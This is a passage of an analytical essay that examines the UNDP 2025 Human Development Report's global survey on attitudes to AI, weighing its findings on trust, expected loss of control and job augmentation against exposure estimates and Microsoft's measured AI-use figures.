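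The use of web questionnaires in Germany and the United States can't explain much of the expected loss of control. The very high group's average change was −13.3 points across eight countries with nearly equal sample sizes. If the six countries surveyed by telephone had shown no change, Germany and the United States would each have needed a drop of about 53 points to produce that average. Even if those two had each had a large drop of 25 points, the other six would still have fallen by more than 9 on average.

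Respondents' politeness to interviewers is also less of a problem here than elsewhere in the survey. People who exaggerate how content they are would probably do so on both control questions, so most of the exaggeration would cancel out when UNDP subtracts one answer from the other.

The trust question has no such protection. The two countries surveyed online had the lowest figures in the table, and politeness to interviewers may have raised the figures elsewhere. Politeness can't explain the whole gap, since fewer than half of Australians and Greeks were confident even when speaking to an interviewer. The Melbourne team's online survey also found more trust in emerging economies, although its better-off panel members there could themselves create a gap.

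Some people may have been reluctant to criticise AI because they associate it with their government. This seems most likely in China, where the state strongly promotes AI. Such reluctance would affect answers about government use of AI even more, but it may be hard to detect there, because people who report high confidence in the government could be either sincere or cautious. A list experiment could help, because people report only how many statements on a list they agree with, not which ones. A random half get a list with one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share who agree with it. UNDP's questionnaire has no questions of this kind.

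Researchers could settle some of these questions with the UNDP data file. It should let them compare people of the same age and education in different HDI groups, then check whether those who know more about AI or use it more often trust it less. The questionnaire also includes an item on whether people feel more exposed to AI than they want to be, which is a much better test of UNDP's exposure explanation than national income. If people who felt overexposed expected a larger loss of control than others in their country did, the explanation would look considerably stronger.

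Public debate, the quality of public services and the survey mode are harder to study this way because they vary mainly or entirely between countries, and the survey covered only 21. The data also can't show how much more trusting Germans and Americans would have sounded if an interviewer had asked the questions.

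## How did Conceição and the Report read the answers, and does the reading hold?

The Report uses the survey in an argument about how poorer countries can develop, which starts with development problems that have little to do with AI. UNDP projected that the global HDI would rise less in 2024 than in any year since 1990, except the crisis years of 2020 and 2021. The gap between low and very high HDI countries had also grown for four years in a row.

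Many countries escaped poverty by building factories, exporting what they made and moving people from farms into factory jobs. UNDP writes that a "triple squeeze" of scarce outside finance, trade tensions and automation is making this harder. A firm in a rich country that automates has less reason to look for cheap labour abroad. A factory in a poorer country needs the same expensive machines to compete, so it can grow without hiring many people. In many poorer countries, people who leave farming now go straight into service jobs.

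Respondents in poorer countries expected to use AI soon, and more people overall expected it to open up new roles than to change or replace their jobs. UNDP argues that governments should steer AI towards working with people, which it calls building a "complementarity economy". It warns that high hopes will otherwise end in "development disappointment".

### How AI is supposed to create jobs

In his July 2025 article for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, Conceição explains how this might work. Poorer countries have plenty of workers but few experts. AI could give a village nurse or a small business owner some of a specialist's know-how, and so make services more productive. He asks whether demand for those services would grow enough to create more jobs, and answers "Perhaps", provided that people look for ways to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them.

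That condition may not be enough. Suppose AI lets a tutor teach twice as many pupils, and the price of a lesson halves. If families then buy three times as many lessons, there is work for 50 percent more tutors. If they buy only one and a half times as many, a quarter of the tutors lose their jobs, even though AI only assists tutors. So augmentation can also reduce employment, depending on how much more of a service people buy when it gets cheaper.

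UNDP's partial answer is that if AI makes teaching and healthcare more personal and therefore better, people may want more of both, and demand for teachers and health workers could rise. This is plausible in countries that are short of both. But governments pay most teachers, and a government without money won't hire more just because lessons have improved.

Conceição also warns against what the economist Daron Acemoğlu calls "so-so" AI, which takes over tasks people already do well without making the economy much more productive. For example, a firm might replace a clerk with a chatbot that answers customers about as well. The firm saves a little on wages, but the clerk loses a job and hardly anyone else benefits.

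To discourage this, UNDP suggests rebalancing taxes between labour and capital, subsidising firms that adopt tools that assist workers, and giving workers a say in how employers use AI. The Report gives an example from Las Vegas, where a union had won the right to bargain over new technology at 34 casino resorts. The union used that right to change an app that dictated the order in which housekeepers cleaned rooms.

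These policies are hardest to carry out in the countries where hopes were highest. Collective agreements do little for people without a formal employer. An estimated 88 percent of jobs in India are informal, according to UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*, a December 2025 report on Asia and the Pacific. Subsidies need tax revenue, and the Human Development Report notes that developing economies struggle to raise more than 15 percent of GDP in taxes.

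### The "big unknown"

The survey shows what people thought would happen to their jobs. To gauge what could happen, the report office used estimates of "exposure", meaning the share of jobs with tasks that generative AI could do or help with. It based these on employment data from the International Labour Organization (ILO) and a 2023 method by the ILO researchers Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond, who had the language model GPT-4 score how well AI could do each task in an occupation. If AI could do nearly all the tasks, they counted the occupation as exposed to automation. If it could do some tasks well but not others, they counted it as exposed to augmentation. They called the occupations in between the "big unknown", because these could be either automated or augmented.

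Conceição writes that about 10 percent of jobs are exposed to augmentation in every HDI group. For each job exposed to automation, there are 20 exposed to augmentation in low HDI countries, but only 3 in very high HDI countries. Per 1,000 workers, that works out roughly as follows:

| | Low HDI | Very high HDI |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed to augmentation | 100 | 100 |
| Exposed to automation | 5 | 33 |

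AI could augment about the same number of jobs in poor countries as in rich ones, so the 20-to-1 ratio doesn't show that poor countries have far more to gain from it. The ratio is higher in poor countries because they have fewer jobs that AI could automate, presumably since fewer people there do office work.

Both ratios also leave out the "big unknown", which is the largest category in every HDI group. In low HDI countries it must therefore cover at least about 100 workers per 1,000. Taking it as exactly 100, the ratio of augmented to automated jobs would be:

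- 40 to 1 if AI ends up augmenting all of those jobs (200 against 5)
- just under 3 to 1 if it augments half and automates half (150 against 55)
- about 1 to 1 if it automates all of them (100 against 105)

So the estimates are compatible with very different futures. Conceição accepts this, writing that the outcome for these jobs depends on future progress in AI and on how people choose to respond. AI progress may matter more than the Report's title suggests. GPT-4 scored the tasks in 2023, and AI systems have become much more capable since, which has probably pushed some occupations closer to automation.

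It also matters who makes the choices. If an American company replaces its call centre in Nairobi with software, Kenya's government has little say. UNDP acknowledges that only a few people have much power over AI, but it addresses its advice to policymakers "at different levels", many of whom can influence only how people use AI in their own country.

The Report overreaches a little when it connects these estimates to people's hopes. UNDP writes that new opportunities may outweigh automation if governments adopt the right policies, and that the exposure data "seem to confirm this". But the data cover only existing jobs, so they can't confirm it. They don't support the survey's augmentation result either, since that question was about new job roles.

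Workers can also count as exposed to augmentation without using AI. UNDP notes that many workers in Latin America whose jobs could benefit from AI don't use a computer at work.

### What the hopes add to the case

Most of the Report's case for action doesn't depend on the survey. If only a fifth of respondents had expected AI to help them at work, factory jobs would still be getting scarcer, and governments would still have reason to prefer AI that helps workers. They might even have more reason, since the pessimism could be well founded.

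Governments can learn something about demand from people's optimism. If people in Nigeria or Bangladesh want to use AI for schoolwork and medical advice, money spent on electricity and internet access is less likely to be wasted. UNDP makes this argument in its launch press release, where it says people's expectations make it more urgent to close gaps in electricity and internet access.

The release goes further and says the survey shows people across the world are ready for a "reset" of how countries approach development. But the questionnaire has no questions about such a reset, what governments should do about AI, or whether people would accept higher taxes or new rules to steer it. Someone can expect AI to make them more productive and still want the government to stay out of it.

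The warning about disappointment has a different weakness. People will be disappointed only if they expect more than they get, and the survey can't show whether their expectations were too high. Some evidence comes from UNDP's Accelerator Labs, which test new approaches to development in individual countries. The report office asked labs in 16 countries what their work had taught them about how people see AI. Boy (2025), in *What do we learn when we listen to the Global Majority*, writes that labs sometimes had to temper people's unrealistic belief that AI could be applied to almost anything. People had generally heard of AI, but many knew little about how it works or when they were using it.

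The labs also found more doubt than the survey's headline figures suggest. Most reported mixed feelings about AI. In a survey of 11,000 people in Belarus, almost half trusted AI, but mostly only if they understood how the algorithms worked. Small shop owners in Ecuador saw AI as somewhat irrelevant to their daily lives. In Guinea, people with few digital skills spoke of "talking to robots" and were afraid because they didn't know who might be controlling the robots. UNDP's survey offered only fixed answers, so respondents couldn't express reactions like these.

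In Trinidad and Tobago, 62 percent of respondents had mixed feelings. 46 percent trusted AI to make decisions that could affect human lives, and 42 percent didn't. With only 211 people surveyed, that difference is too small to show which view was more common.

The consultations cover some countries the survey missed. Seven of the 16 labs are in Latin America and the Caribbean, where GeoPoll surveyed only Brazil, and Bangladesh is the only country in both exercises. But the labs mostly supplied their staff's impressions, and Boy describes the results as "signals rather than representative views". The consultations are more useful for understanding what people might have meant by their survey answers than for estimating how many people held a particular view.

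### A cloudy glass

UNDP introduces the results on jobs by summing up people's expectations as "a cloudy glass half full", which fits those results reasonably well. It fits even the very high HDI group, where people expected less from AI but still expected augmentation more often than automation. The gap was about 12 points there, compared with 7 in the low and medium HDI group, so on balance people in rich countries were at least as hopeful about their work as people in poorer ones.

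The reading doesn't fit the distrust of AI in very high HDI countries, or the loss of control that people there expected. The overview charts that expected loss, but the sentence introducing the chart only compares younger and older people. A reader who skips the chart could easily miss that the expected loss was concentrated in very high HDI countries.

This is also a problem for the Report's policy advice. UNDP treats agency as central to human development, so an AI that makes people more productive but leaves them feeling less in control would fail by UNDP's own standard. A complementarity economy might help if workers get a real say over the tools they use. But many fears about AI, such as deepfakes or the loss of privacy, have little to do with whether it augments people's jobs.

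### Use after one year

Respondents said what they expected to do over the next 12 months, a period that ended between November 2025 and January 2026. Microsoft estimates AI use over this period from anonymised data from its own products, adjusted for differences in devices, internet access and population. The figures below, given as percentages of people aged 15 to 64, come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), except those for South Africa, which IT-Online reported from the same study.

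| | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9 | 24.7 | 27.5 |
| Global South | 13.1 | 14.1 | 15.4 |
| World | 15.1 | 16.3 | 17.8 |
| Australia | – | 36.9 | 39.5 |
| Republic of Korea | – | 30.7 | 37.1 |
| United States | – | 28.3 | 31.3 |
| Germany | – | 28.6 | 31.1 |
| South Africa | – | 21.1 | 23.1 |

AI use seems at first to have fallen far short of what people expected. About two thirds of respondents outside the very high HDI group had expected to use AI, but measured use in the Global South was about 15 percent.

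But the two sources measure different things. Microsoft counts people who used a generative AI product during a period of three or six months, while UNDP asked about any AI tool over 12 months. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) lists further limits of Microsoft's data. The data cover only selected websites and apps and leave out AI features built into other software. Coverage is weak in Russia and parts of China, and some countries get a regional average because they have too little data of their own.

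The sources also differ on past use. Roughly 58 percent of UNDP's respondents said they had used a tool such as ChatGPT in the previous year, nearly four times Microsoft's world figure for the first half of 2025. Some of that gap comes from who took part in the survey. Whatever the reasons, Microsoft's figure is too far below the use people had already reported to show how many of them failed to do what they planned.

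Growth over time is a fairer test, since Microsoft presumably measured use in much the same way throughout. From the first half of 2025 to early 2026, use grew by about 18 percent in the Global South and 20 percent in the Global North. In UNDP's low and medium group, expected use was more than four times past use. The number of users grew far less than that, which supports the suspicion that the survey's wording produced much of the expected jump. Microsoft's data could still miss some real change. A student who used ChatGPT for fun in 2024 and then for homework in 2025, as they had expected to, would not add to the number of users.

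The comparison between richer and poorer countries is the most telling. Expected use was higher in UNDP's poorer country groups, but Microsoft measured higher use in the Global North, and the gap grew from 9.8 to 12.1 percentage points in under a year. Microsoft may miss more users in poorer countries, for instance if many of them use AI inside a messaging app. But even if it missed no users in the North, it would have to miss over 40 percent of actual users in the South to account for the whole gap in early 2026.

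Lack of interest probably doesn't explain the gap, since so many people wanted to use AI. Microsoft attributes it to unreliable electricity, poor internet access and a lack of digital skills. By its figures, 65.7 percent of people in the Global South have internet access, so two thirds of the population could use AI only if practically everyone online did. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that use was below 10 percent in some of the least developed countries.

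These results support the Report's call for better access. They give less support to the statement in UNDP's launch release that the "democratization of AI is already underway". That statement is true in one sense, since Microsoft's figures imply that about 69 percent of the world's AI users live in the Global South, close to the "nearly 70%" that UNDP gives for developing countries. But that is mostly because about 80 percent of working-age people live there. A person in the Global North was still nearly twice as likely to use AI.

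### UNDP's warning about divergence

Seven months after the Report, UNDP's Asia-Pacific bureau published a gloomier assessment it had commissioned, *The Next Great Divergence*, whose principal author is Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics. The title refers to the Industrial Revolution, when parts of the West pulled far ahead of most other countries. In the study's press release, *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), UNDP warns that AI could reverse decades of catching up by poorer countries.

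In his slides on *The Next Great Divergence*, Schellekens (2025), UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, describes two gaps behind this warning. Richer countries can benefit more from AI because they have the infrastructure and skills, and they can better absorb the damage because they have money to retrain people who lose their jobs. He names Viet Nam and the Philippines as countries where workers could lose their jobs without such support. This makes the exposure figures for low HDI countries less reassuring, because even if fewer jobs there are open to automation, losing one can do more harm.

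In both publications, policy can change the outcome, and the Human Development Report also mentions "wider economic divergence" as a possible result of bad choices. They differ on what is likely to happen if governments do little. Conceição treats the outcome as open. Schellekens says in his slides that AI may help poorer countries catch up, but that the forces driving countries apart are "likely to dominate". At a press briefing in Geneva, he said more bluntly that AI was "heralding a new era of rising inequality between countries", according to Khaleej Times' *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns* (2025).

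The later warning about divergence, in *The Next Great Divergence*, rests mainly on data about infrastructure, skills and jobs. Some readers may think it rests on the survey. In *UN report warns AI may widen gap between rich and poor*, on the Gulf News site, Abraham calls *The Next Great Divergence* the new Human Development Report and says UNDP conducted the survey for it. UNDP had conducted the survey for the earlier 2025 Human Development Report, and neither the press release nor Schellekens's slides mention the survey.

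The report office kept using the survey for its original purpose. In a slide presentation, apparently for the UN Statistical Commission in early 2026, UNDP calls the survey "AI in the Eyes of the World" and repeats its results on expected use, control and jobs. The slides end by repeating the Report's recommendations, including the complementarity economy, almost word for word. The slide on expected use cites only the survey, although Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) had probably come out by then, with figures for the months when respondents' one-year expectations could first be checked.
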